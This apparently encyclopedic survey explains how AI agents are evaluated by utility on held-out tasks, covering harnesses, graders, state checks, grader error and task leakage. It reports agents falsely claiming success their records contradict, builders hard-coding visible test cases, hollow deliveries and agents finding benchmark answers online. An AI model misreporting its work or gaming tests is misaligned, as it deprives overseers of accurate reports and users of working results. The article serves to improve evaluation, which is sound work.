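# Evaluating AI agents by the utility they achieve on held-out tasks

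## Agents, utility and unseen tasks

An AI agent is a system that observes an environment and acts in it over many steps to carry out a task, such as repairing a program, booking a flight or settling a customer's complaint. A common way to evaluate an agent is to give it tasks that neither it nor its builder has seen and score the results. A utility function assigns each result a number, with higher numbers for results that are better for the people who want the task done. The agent's average score on the unseen tasks is an estimate of how well it would do in use. Much of the difficulty in evaluating agents is that this average can differ from how well they actually do in use.

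### The agent and its harness

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, defines an agent broadly as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A software agent receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets as input, and acts by writing files, sending packets and displaying things on a screen. Russell and Norvig admit that even a pocket calculator fits the definition, though treating it as an agent doesn't help explain how it works.

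The agents that people now test are a narrower class. They typically consist of a language model and a harness, the code around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs its steps. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) study the source code of eleven such systems and summarise an agent as a model plus a harness. They warn against confusing this harness with an "evaluation harness", the software around a finished agent that feeds it tasks and collects the scores.

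Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) describe the loop in *MedicalHarness*. At each step, the harness assembles a context from instructions, tool descriptions and part of the history, and passes it to the model, which responds with an action. The harness executes the action in the environment, records the result, updates its state and then checks whether to stop. A run is one complete attempt at one task. Because the model draws its responses from a probability distribution, two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently.

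The harness affects scores more than a reader of model rankings might expect. Wang and colleagues ran five models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in outcomes. On tasks that required finding one fact in a very long patient history, the same Gemma model averaged 0.49 under the ZeroClaw harness and 0.77 under OpenAI's Codex. The exact share of variance depends on which models and harnesses are compared, and these were open models of modest size, so the figure may not hold for the largest commercial systems. But a score still depends on both the model and the harness, so a report that names only the model omits part of what produced the score.

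### Why outcomes count

A chatbot's answer is what the user asked for, but an agent's final message is usually only a report on its work, and that report can be false. Anthropic's engineering guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run by saying it has booked the flight, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, likewise contrasts end-to-end outcomes with plausibility.

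The principle predates language models. Russell and Norvig argue for scoring the states of the environment, because an agent that scored itself could get a perfect score simply by believing it had performed perfectly. They also warn against scoring activity. If a designer rewards a cleaning robot for the amount of dirt it picks up, the robot can maximize its reward by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Rewarding the robot for a clean floor instead removes this incentive.

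An agent's answer still counts when the user asked for one. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for agents that handle untrusted data, includes a task in which the user asks how many appointments they have on a certain day. The check for each task therefore examines the agent's output as well as the state of the environment before and after the run.

### Expected and realised utility

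The simplest utility function gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, as the checks in *AgentDojo* do. Many tasks need finer grades. *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a taxi that can reach its destination by several routes, some quicker, safer or cheaper than others. A utility function for this task has to specify how much safety a gain in speed is worth. The agent in *Intelligent Agents* uses its utility function to choose actions, whereas in an evaluation the function belongs to the evaluator, and the agent need not contain anything like it.

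Outcomes vary, so what matters is the average that an agent would reach over everything it could meet. Decision theorists define the expected utility of an act as the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out this definition at length. Applied to an agent *a*, it becomes

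U(a) = E[u(x, y)]

where x is a task, y is the outcome when the agent attempts it, u is the utility function, and E stands for the average over both kinds of chance: which task turns up, and how the run goes. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, use a quantity of the same shape, the total reward an agent can expect in an environment, before averaging it over all computable environments.

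Nobody can compute U(a) for a real agent, since that would take every task it might ever face. The evaluator instead picks n held-out tasks, runs the agent once on each, and takes the mean:

Û(a) = (1/n) × [u(x₁, y₁) + u(x₂, y₂) + … + u(xₙ, yₙ)]

This is the agent's realised utility, and it is evidence about expected utility as a poll is evidence about an election. Published scores often have this form, but what they measure depends on how u is defined. *SkillTester* (2026), a benchmark for the add-on skills that extend an agent, reports a "utility" that is the plain mean of its task scores. A task earns the full 100 points only if the agent succeeds with the skill and fails without it, so the mean measures what the skill adds, not the agent's success rate.

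The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a closely related distinction in *New Report*, which introduced its February 2026 publication on evaluation statistics. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they must account for the role of chance in which questions were included in the test. A difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

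Inferring an agent's performance on future tasks from its test results requires test tasks that are representative of those future tasks. If a task's solution was in the model's training data, or the builder adjusted the harness until the agent solved that task, success on it may show little more than memory or tuning. Legg and Hutter describe the extreme case of a machine that consists of special-purpose algorithms for IQ-test puzzles, which could earn a respectable IQ and be next to useless at anything else. Builders need development tasks to learn from, and evaluators need separate tasks that stay hidden. NIST has started a programme that evaluates models on such blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

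### An agent that handles refunds

Suppose a firm lets an agent handle refund requests. In 99% of cases the agent settles the request properly, which the firm values at +1. In the other 1% it does something costly, such as paying a large sum to a fraudster, which the firm values at −200. Having no agent at all counts as 0. The expected utility per case is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−200) = −1.01

and the firm would do better without the agent.

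Suppose the firm tests the agent on 20 held-out cases before deciding. The probability that all 20 go well is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, which gives an average of +1. The probability that exactly one goes wrong is about 16.5%, which gives an average of −9.05. Two or more failures make up the small remainder. No test of 20 cases can therefore give a result close to the true average of −1.01. The method is unbiased, since the results would average out to −1.01 over many such tests, but the firm runs only one, and its most likely result has the wrong sign. The spread of the scores would not reveal the risk either, because all 20 scores would be identical in that case.

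Twenty cases is a realistic number. Anthropic's guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks, because early changes to an agent have large effects that a small sample can detect. It adds that more mature agents may need larger tests. A larger test is essential for detecting rare disasters. With 50 cases, the refund agent still has a 61% chance of a perfect score, and the firm would need 299 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The guide also suggests drawing the first tasks from real failures. This helps to expose the costly cases, but a test that over-represents such cases no longer estimates the average over ordinary requests unless the evaluator reweights the results.

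By the law of large numbers, the average over many independent and identically distributed trials is very probably close to the expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, however, that many decisions do not repeat often enough for this to help, and that trials can fail to be independent. This could easily happen with refunds, because once one fraudster finds a request that works, others will send it too, and the losses will happen together.

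The size of the loss matters as much as its frequency. The refund agent breaks even at a loss of 99. If the firm valued a bad case at −50, the expected utility would be +0.49 and the agent would be worth having, even though its behaviour and the ranking of outcomes would be unchanged. Calculating expected utility therefore requires someone to choose numbers that reflect how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking doesn't show.

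### Three meanings of "utility"

The word covers at least three quantities, and the refund agent has a different value for each.

Decision theorists today mostly use utility to measure preference. One outcome has more utility than another for a person if that person prefers it, and the person's preferences over gambles determine how large the difference is. The figure of −1.01 is utility in this sense, based on the firm's preferences.

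Money is a different scale from utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 argument that each further coin is worth less to someone who already has many. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000 or nothing, but a pauper cannot. Similarly, a mistaken £200 refund matters much less to an airline than to a corner shop. An evaluator who scores an agent in pounds assumes that every pound counts equally, which is a reasonable assumption for small sums but a poor one for ruinous sums.

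The third meaning comes from agent security, where researchers study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page in the hope that the agent will follow them. Debenedetti and colleagues define "benign utility" as the share of user tasks that an agent solves when nobody attacks it. Their "utility under attack" is the share of attacked cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects. They report the attacker's success rate separately. *SecOPD* (2026), which tests a defence against prompt injection, still uses "utility" to mean user-task success, and notes that a single run can count as a success for both the user and the attacker. On this scale the refund agent scores 0.99, so a reader who mistook the score for expected utility would deploy the agent even though it loses value on an average day.

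### The steps of an evaluation

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) presents a draft guide that divides the work into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. When an evaluator scores an agent by utility, it helps to split the first stage into three parts.

1. The evaluator writes a specification of what the agent must achieve and what it must not do. For refunds this might include checking the customer's identity and never paying above a set limit. Anthropic observes that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about edge cases, and that writing the tests forces them to settle the matter.
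2. The evaluator turns the specification into a score, with a grader (a program, a model or a person) to assign it. The choice between −200 and −50 for a bad refund belongs here, before anyone has seen a result, since a later choice could decide which agent wins.
3. The evaluator collects held-out tasks that resemble the work the agent will do, and keeps them away from the agent and its builder.
4. The agent runs on those tasks, preferably several times on each. Wang and colleagues gave every run a one-hour limit and a sandbox that hid the graders, the correct answers and the other runs.
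5. The evaluator averages the scores and compares them with an alternative: another agent, the staff who do the work now, or no agent at all. The refund agent loses to the last of these, which a pass rate of 99% would never reveal.

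## Checking an agent against a specification

To score an agent against a specification, an evaluator has to decide what evidence would show that the agent met each requirement and how much weight to give each requirement. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is unusually explicit about this step. The benchmark asks coding agents to build or improve other agents, and divides every written requirement into four parts. The goal describes what the agent is for. The interface contract specifies how to launch it and which files it must deliver. The constraints limit what the builder may edit, install or call, and the resources are the data, models and search tools it can use.

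One task asks for an agent that translates scientific PDFs and produces a viewer with the original and the translation side by side. The interface contract is easy to check, because a program can test whether the agent starts and whether it delivers a PDF that opens. An agent that fails either check scores zero. The resource limit is 600 seconds per request, and an agent that exceeds it also scores zero. The goal is harder to score, since a translation can be mostly faithful and still garble a table, so a judge applies a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Accurate text and terminology earn up to 35 points, accurate formulas and data earn up to another 35, and the remaining 30 cover layout, the viewer and similar matters.

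These weights are a utility function that someone had to choose, just as the firm in the refund example had to choose −200 or −50. Because an agent could collect a respectable total from a polished document that misleads its reader, AgentSWE also caps the total. However good the rest is, the cap is 35 if the agent leaves a quarter of the text untranslated and 45 if the translation contains a serious reversal of meaning.

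### What each kind of grader catches

The grader could compare the agent's actions with a reference sequence. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in workplace software such as Slack and Google Calendar, calls this "trace matching". Trace matching catches forbidden steps, but unlike grading based on results, it also fails an agent that reaches the right result by a different route.

For software, the usual grader is a set of tests. According to Epoch AI, SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source Python projects, runs two sets of tests on each patch: one that the original code failed and a correct fix should pass, and one that the code already passed and should still pass. Tests are easy to run and give the same result each time, but they only catch faults that somebody thought to test for. They can also require things that aren't in the specification. OpenAI describes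 a SWE-bench task in which a patch passes only if it issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers chose in a discussion the agent couldn't see. A patch that fixed the reported problem would therefore almost certainly fail.

A judge with a rubric can recognise a good answer in many wordings, which makes it suitable for reports, translations and messages to customers. However, the judge can be wrong, and the grader may not compute what the written rubric describes. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) had coding assistants write evaluations for 20 agents. The assistants tended to plan sensible rubrics about meaning and then write code that counted keywords. Only 17.5% of the baseline evaluations ran and gave meaningful results on the first attempt. The researchers' own system, which gives the assistant instructions,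 templates and current documentation, reached 65%.

Some tasks come with their own measure, or native objective, such as the share of research questions an agent answers correctly. Using it saves the evaluator from inventing a rubric, but any fault in the original grader carries over into the evaluation. The last option is to ask the people who would use the work whether they accept it. They can notice problems that no written criterion covers, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another.

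### Checking the records an agent leaves

An agent that handles refunds or bookings works mostly by changing records, which a grader can read directly. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Their test environment, ThinkingBox, comes from Microsoft and has 507 customer-service and internal-support tasks. The agent talks to a simulated user and uses tools to work on a fictional company's databases. Afterwards, a program compares the databases with a correct final state that the researchers prepared in advance. The run fails if a change is missing, a value is wrong, or the agent made an extra change, such as a duplicate ticket.

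Some requirements can't be checked by looking at a database. Microsoft gives the example of telling a hotel guest that a room preference is not guaranteed. For 30 of the tasks, a model therefore also answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the agent's final message. A run gets credit only if it passes every check.

One failed run shows why the records matter. A newly promoted employee asked for write access to an admin panel. The agent tried to grant it but got an error because it first had to remove the employee's existing read-only access. It then told the employee that it had updated his access. The conversation reads like a success, but the access record and the required support ticket were missing from the databases.

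Li and colleagues calculated how many such failures weaker graders would have accepted. Across 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, a grader that required only a clean closing message would have accepted 84.86%. Also requiring that the agent had called a tool that changes records would have lowered this to 80.88%, and requiring that the last tool response contain no explicit errors would have lowered it further to 67.24%.

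State checks also have gaps. On 477 of the 507 tasks, the final message doesn't count, so an agent that makes the right change but misdescribes it to the customer still passes. Each task has a single correct final state, so the benchmark excludes work with several defensible outcomes. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, notes that a correct decision fails if the agent records it with nonstandard field values.

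The simulated user is another source of error. In an audit, two AI judges flagged 6.33% of its replies as containing unsupported or contradictory claims. The rate ranged from 0.39% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.88% in those with GPT-5.2. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these flags, so the true rates are probably lower. Uneven rates could still favour some agents over others.

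Each model attempted each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.50%, and passed 47.53% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. If it had an independent 66.5% chance on every attempt at every task, it would pass 20 in a row only about 0.03% of the time. Its actual rate was much higher because its results varied little on most tasks: it always passed 241, never passed 106, and had mixed results on the other 160. GPT-5.4 had nearly the same average success rate, 65.36%, but its estimated rate for 20 successes in a row was only 30.62%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success rate and second on 20 successes in a row. A firm that needs dependable service might reasonably choose a model by its rate of 20 successes in a row.

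A state check can also give the wrong result if it runs too early. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, replayed fixed tool calls to a service that applied each change after a delay of between 0 and 250 milliseconds. All 200 changes eventually succeeded, but a check at the moment the run ended recorded only the 50 that had no delay. When two runs shared the service, late changes from the first run altered the second run's result in 150 of 200 pairs. This never happened when each run had separate storage, or when the researchers waited for the change to finish and then restored and checked the original value. The researchers chose the delays, so these counts show that the problem can occur but don't estimate how common it is in published benchmarks. It could easily occur with a refund that a payment system posts overnight.

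### AgentSWE: commissioning an agent

AgentSWE, which appeared in October 2026, combines most of these graders. It involves two agents at once. A coding agent, the builder, receives the written requirement and delivers a second agent, and the builder's score depends on what the second agent does on held-out cases. Wang, Qian and colleagues define the fidelity of the delivered agent as

F = V · E[μ]

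where V is a validity gate and μ is graded satisfaction. V equals 1 if the delivered agent launches, produces readable output and respects the limits on what the builder may change, and 0 otherwise. μ measures, from 0 to 1, how well the agent satisfies the requirement on one case, and E is the average over cases and runs, as before. This is expected utility with a gate in front, so good work elsewhere can't compensate for breaking a basic condition. In practice the benchmark applies many of the gates to individual runs. An agent that crashes on two of six cases gets zero for those two and keeps its points on the others.

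The 25 tasks fall into three families. Ten Creation tasks start from an empty workspace and ask for a complete agent. Ten Editing tasks ask for new features in an existing product, such as the coding agents OpenHands and Aider, and here satisfaction has two parts:

μ = μ_new ∧ μ_old

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the new feature has to work and everything the product already did has to keep working. A refund agent that learned to handle exchanges but stopped checking customers' identities would fail this condition.

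The five Optimization tasks start from a working agent and an existing benchmark that scores it from 0 to 100. The builder's result is the share of the remaining gap that it closes:

γ = min{1, (J_new − J_start) / (100 − J_start)}

where J is the benchmark score. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, raised an agent's score on the web-research benchmark BrowseComp from 4 to 35, which closes 31/96 of the gap, or 32.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lowered a customer-service agent's score from 50 to 25, for a result of −50%.

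Under this formula, each point gained counts for more when the starting score is high. Going from 80 to 90 closes half the gap to 100, while going from 10 to 20 closes a ninth of it. The result also depends on random variation in the starting score. The same starting agent for PinchBench, a set of office-productivity tasks, scored between 21.3 and 67.7 in five separate measurements, so small differences in γ mean little.

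There are 150 development cases and 365 held-out cases. Each Creation or Editing task has two development cases and six held-out cases, and the Optimization tasks account for the rest. During development, the builder can submit versions of its agent and receive scores and feedback on the development cases. The evaluator then freezes the delivered agent and runs it in isolation on the held-out cases, which also test clauses of the requirement that the development cases leave out. All delivered agents in a family call the same underlying model, so differences between them come from what the builder contributed, such as prompts, tools and error handling.

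For Creation and Editing, a model then judges the output, the record of the run and the resulting state. In one held-out case for OpenHands, the delivered agent had to recover interrupted work after a crash, and it achieved none of the five required outcomes. Those failures capped its score at 10 out of 100. It earned 4 points, including 2 for honestly reporting that it was blocked.

The main comparison ran five models as builders in OpenAI's Codex harness, with these average results:

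| Builder | Creation (0–100) | Editing (0–100) | Optimization (% of gap closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 23.9 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 31.6 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.1 | 31.6 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 | 14.0 | −7.1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The best averages were 19.1 on Creation and 31.6 on Editing. Of the 50 Creation runs, 20 scored zero and only three scored above 50, all on theorem proving or bug repair. In Optimization, 13 of the 25 delivered agents beat the agent their builder started from, nine did worse and three matched it.

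Development scores showed almost no sign of this. Eleven Creation runs ended development with a score of 90 or more, but their deliveries averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. Part of that drop reflects the wider coverage of the held-out cases rather than overfitting. The Optimization tasks give a cleaner comparison because their development and held-out cases come from the same pool. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on development cases and 1.8 on held-out cases. Some of this difference is also due to selection, since picking the best of several versions on 10 to 50 cases favours versions that scored well by chance.

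### Why the delivered agents failed

Wang, Qian and colleagues identify three recurring failures in the builders' work. The first is overfitting to the visible cases. One Creation agent had its two development cases written into its code. On PinchBench, two DeepSeek builders sorted tasks by keyword and gave the agent prepared instructions for the categories they had seen. Their agents gained 8.1 and 59.4 points in development but lost about 15 points each on held-out cases. Better feedback might not have prevented such failures, since in eight of ten Editing runs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the final delivery still violated a requirement named in the development feedback.

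Many deliveries were also hollow, meaning the code looked complete but did little or nothing when it ran. In Creation, 157 of 270 recorded held-out runs failed a validity gate, nearly all because the agent exited with an error or ran out of time. Reading the code would not have revealed this. A model that reviewed the source without running it gave an average of 44.2 to deliveries that later scored zero and 45.8 to the others, excluding Qwen3.6, which was lowest on both measures. One hollow documentation agent passed every gate even though it left four of its five required kinds of output empty in every case.

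Finally, builders and their agents sometimes claimed successes that their own records contradicted. Such claims appeared in 6 of 42 final reports in Creation and 3 of 19 in Optimization. All reports of partial failure were consistent with the records. In Editing, 13 of the 33 deliveries contained agents that reported outcomes their own logs or state contradicted. Accepting these reports would be the same mistake as trusting the flight-booking agent's statement that it had booked a flight.

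The scores stayed low when the researchers changed the conditions. On two Creation tasks, providing two development cases instead of none raised the average by about 30 points, but providing four instead of two made no difference on one task and lowered the average on the other. Another builder, given 2.5 times as long for each case, averaged 70.3 at the end of development and 31.5 on the held-out cases.

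The ranking of the builders is much less secure. The main comparison has only one build per builder and task, and scores can vary widely between builds. Three attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol at the same Editing task scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. The harness also matters, since GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 on PDF translation under Codex and 42.8 under OpenCode. The comparison included no Claude or Gemini model. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the task materials, which the researchers then revised. It also ran inside the delivered Creation agents and judged their output. A blind spot in that model could therefore affect several stages, although GPT-5.6 Sol didn't get the top Creation score.

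### How grader error can reverse a ranking

Suppose an agent truly succeeds on a share p of its runs. The grader accepts every success, but it also wrongly accepts a share α of the failures. The observed success rate is then

p + (1 − p)α

Agent A succeeds half the time, and the grader accepts 10% of its failures, so its score is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.55. Agent B succeeds 53% of the time, but the grader accepts only 2% of its failures, so its score is 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.02 = 0.539. A therefore scores higher, although B is the better agent. Testing on more tasks would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking, because the average scores would converge to these same values. If B's figures stay the same, A scores higher whenever the grader accepts more than about 7.9% of A's failures.

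If the grader had the same α for both agents, their ranking would stay the same, but the gap between their scores would be multiplied by 1 − α. The strictest weak grader in the ThinkingBox analysis had an α of 67.24%, which would make a true difference of 10 points look like 3.3. Scores would also be far too high. The 12 models in that analysis succeeded on 34.4% of their runs, but that grader would have passed about 78.5%, assuming it accepted all the real successes.

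The same grader can have different false-accept rates for two agents because they fail in different ways, even if neither is trying to exploit it. In ThinkingBox, 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's failures involved a tool error, failed precondition or unsuccessful lookup from which it didn't recover, compared with 67.4% of o3-pro's. In another 27.8% of o3-pro's failures, its changes to the records went through but were wrong. A grader that checked mainly for tool errors would probably accept a larger share of o3-pro's failures than of Claude Opus 5's.

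Graders also reject good work. If β is the share of successes that the grader rejects, the observed rate becomes

p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

As agents improve, α matters less and β matters more. A perfect agent would score 1 − β, and evaluators could mistake that limit for a limit on the agent's ability.

An evaluator can estimate false acceptances by checking a sample of accepted runs by hand. About 9 in 100 accepted runs would be failures for agent A, and fewer than 2 in 100 for agent B. If the grader rejects no successes, the evaluator can recover the true success rates of 0.50 and 0.53 by multiplying each agent's observed rate by the share of its accepted runs that actually succeeded. Checking a sample of rejected runs can reveal false rejections in the same way.

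### Auditing the tasks and graders

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, argue that many apparent agent failures come from broken task specifications, unstated assumptions and rigid scripts that penalise valid alternatives. They use language models to look for these faults, and a full audit of 50 bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The auditor, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7, read each task's instructions, environment setup and grading code. It reported that 25.7% of the tasks had a major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable. The rate was 20.6% for agent and tool-use benchmarks and 14.1% for coding benchmarks. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% of tasks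 were flawed in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that software developers had screened.

The faults are often mundane. An agent may be told to sort records but not told the one order the test accepts. It may need git to inspect a project's history when git isn't installed. A test may reject correct output for lacking a final line break, or be so broad that it accepts output that is plainly wrong.

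When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work. Some models' rankings also changed. The higher averages suggest that the faults had caused more wrongful failures than wrongful passes, although the auditor may also have tended to flag tasks that were difficult but sound.

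The auditor makes mistakes too. It found 14 of the 21 faults for which the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had separately proposed fixes. Only 58.3% of its findings closely matched a fault on the maintainers' list, but that understates its accuracy because some of the other findings were real faults that the list had missed. On BixBench, a computational biology benchmark, half of its findings closely matched a known fault. The figure of 25.7% is therefore best read as a rough estimate. Evaluators still have good reason to inspect tasks that every agent fails before concluding that they are hard.

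### Patches that pass the tests but would not be merged

False acceptances are harder to find by reading a benchmark, because someone has to judge the finished work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They said whether they would merge it and, if not, why.

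The maintainers' judgments were also noisy. When METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were still 24.2 percentage points below their test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

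If a merge counts as the true success, these results imply a high false-accept rate. Suppose 60% of an agent's patches pass the tests and half of those deserve merging. Then p is 0.30, and the tests wrongly accept 0.30 of the remaining 0.70, so α is about 43%. False rejections were much rarer. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the screening of SWE-bench Verified for tests that reject valid fixes.

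Whether all of these count as grader errors depends on the specification. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, and the tests should ideally have caught them. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the bug is gone can accept the second group, but maintainers of the code can't. The mix also varied by model. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, so a test score would overstate the quality of its code more. METR's *Research Update* (2025) had found the same pattern in 18 tasks from two large projects, where agents often wrote working code that couldn't easily be used as it was.

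METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they normally rely on, but they were told to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current agents.

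## Keeping the test tasks unseen

Even with an accurate grader, held-out tasks give a fair estimate of expected utility only if neither the agent nor its builder has learned anything about them. In AgentSWE, deliveries that looked nearly perfect on the development cases averaged about 10 out of 100 on the held-out ones. How much the held-out tasks should differ from the development tasks depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude.

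### What "unseen" can mean

An evaluator could test the refund agent on last week's refund requests, which are new cases of a task its builder prepared it for. Handling exchanges would be a new task, and working for an insurance company instead of a shop would be a new domain. A task can also be new in time, if somebody created it after the model finished training, but it may still closely resemble the training data. For example, a refund request written yesterday may be almost identical to one the model was trained on. An old puzzle may be entirely new to the model if nobody ever published it.

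Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, argue that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out set should differ from the tasks used to develop it. They define four levels of generality and checked 17 agent benchmarks against them:

| Level of generality | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable hold-out |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific: one kind of task under fixed conditions | New cases of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
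| Task-specific: one task under changing conditions | Cases from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general: any task in one domain | New tasks | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose: tasks in many domains | New domains | 0 of 2 |

A flight-booking agent belongs at the task-specific level, because it isn't much use if it breaks when the airline redesigns its website. Only 5 of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable hold-out, even counting those whose designers had only said they intended to add one. Seven had no hold-out and no stated plan for one. In many cases the researchers had to guess which level the designers had in mind.

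"AI Agents That Matter" takes its main example from WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit and GitLab. In 2024 an agent called STeP led the WebArena ranking by completing 35.8% of the tasks, more than twice the score of the best agent that WebArena's creators had tested. STeP's developers had written policies for the benchmark's specific tasks. For example, to open a user's profile on the Reddit copy, STeP added "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. This works until the site changes its address format, and one task may need dozens of such policies. If each had a 1% chance of failing, a task that used 30 of them would fail about 26% of the time.

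Kapoor and colleagues argue that a firm choosing a web agent from the WebArena ranking would expect too much of STeP, though they don't blame its developers, who had set out to solve a known list of tasks. WebArena had neither altered versions of its sites, which a task-specific benchmark needs, nor unseen web tasks, which a domain-general benchmark needs. Most agent benchmarks are also small enough that a lookup table of answers could in principle score 100%. The researchers consider such overfitting a more serious problem for agents than test questions in a model's training data, because a developer can program knowledge of the test directly into the agent.

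Researchers still commonly tune an agent on the same benchmark they use to report its score, although some benchmarks from 2026, such as AgentSWE, are much stricter. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined systems that repeatedly rewrite a harness in response to task results. They found that earlier studies had used test cases from the same benchmarks on which they reported their final scores.

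The researchers then ran one such system on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three models. With access to the tests, the system raised the average single-attempt success rate from 67.6% to 69.7%. Running the original harness five times and keeping any attempt that passed the tests gave a success rate of 82.0%. The evolved harnesses also transferred poorly to held-out tasks. Much of the gain reported for such systems may therefore come from making more attempts at known tasks, with little improvement in the harness.

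### How tasks leak

The best-known way for test tasks to leak is through training data. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, which can include published test questions and their solutions, so an agent may have memorised a benchmark before being tested on it. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) point out that no control on what the evaluator reveals during testing protects against memorised test data. They suggest testing on data collected after the model's training cutoff. This protection is temporary, because developers can train later models on the tasks once they are public.

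An agent with web access can also find the answers during a run. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this on six sets of medical questions, mainly with an agent called Tongyi Deep Research. They distinguished three degrees of leakage: the agent's search returns pages that host the benchmark, the agent opens a page with the question's text or source, or it opens a page with both the question and the answer. On MedMCQA, an older and widely copied set, the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. When it found the answer, its accuracy was generally above 95%.

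The effect on overall scores was smaller, at most 4%, partly because the agent could have answered many of these questions anyway. The estimate also depends on the assumption that questions with and without leaks are equally hard. An agent probably searches longer on hard questions and so finds more leaks, which would hide part of the effect. The researchers recommend isolated test environments, private test sets, newly generated questions, and search records that an auditor can inspect.

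Tasks can leak even if nobody outside the evaluator's team reads them, because each published score reveals a little about them. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes how this happens in machine-learning competitions. Teams submit a model, see its score on a hidden data set, and submit again. They keep changes that raise the score and try something else when it falls, so the model gradually comes to depend on the hidden data. Its score keeps rising after its true performance has stopped improving. Hardt warns that a company can make an internal benchmark unreliable in the same way, by testing every new version of a product on it.

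### Choosing by development score: OWE-Bench

A builder with several versions of an agent, or an agent with several drafts of its work, has to choose among them. If they can't use held-out scores, the obvious substitute is the development score. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) measured how well this substitute works. Their benchmark, released by the company Mercor in November 2026, has 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or making a database faster, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Agents can search the web only in a snapshot from 1 October 2026, so they can't find anything published about the benchmark after that date.

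The agent receives example cases to develop against. A separate program then scores its final submission on hidden cases that the agent can't inspect or query. Fourteen models attempted each task eight times. On 21 of the tasks, the researchers also scored every submission on the example cases with the same formula, so each submission had both a development score and a hidden score.

Of each model's eight attempts at a task, the one with the best development score had a hidden score 6.4 points higher, on average, than a random attempt (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 7.6). Choosing the attempt with the best hidden score would have gained about twice as much. Development scores also ranked the models in almost the same order as hidden scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean identical orders.

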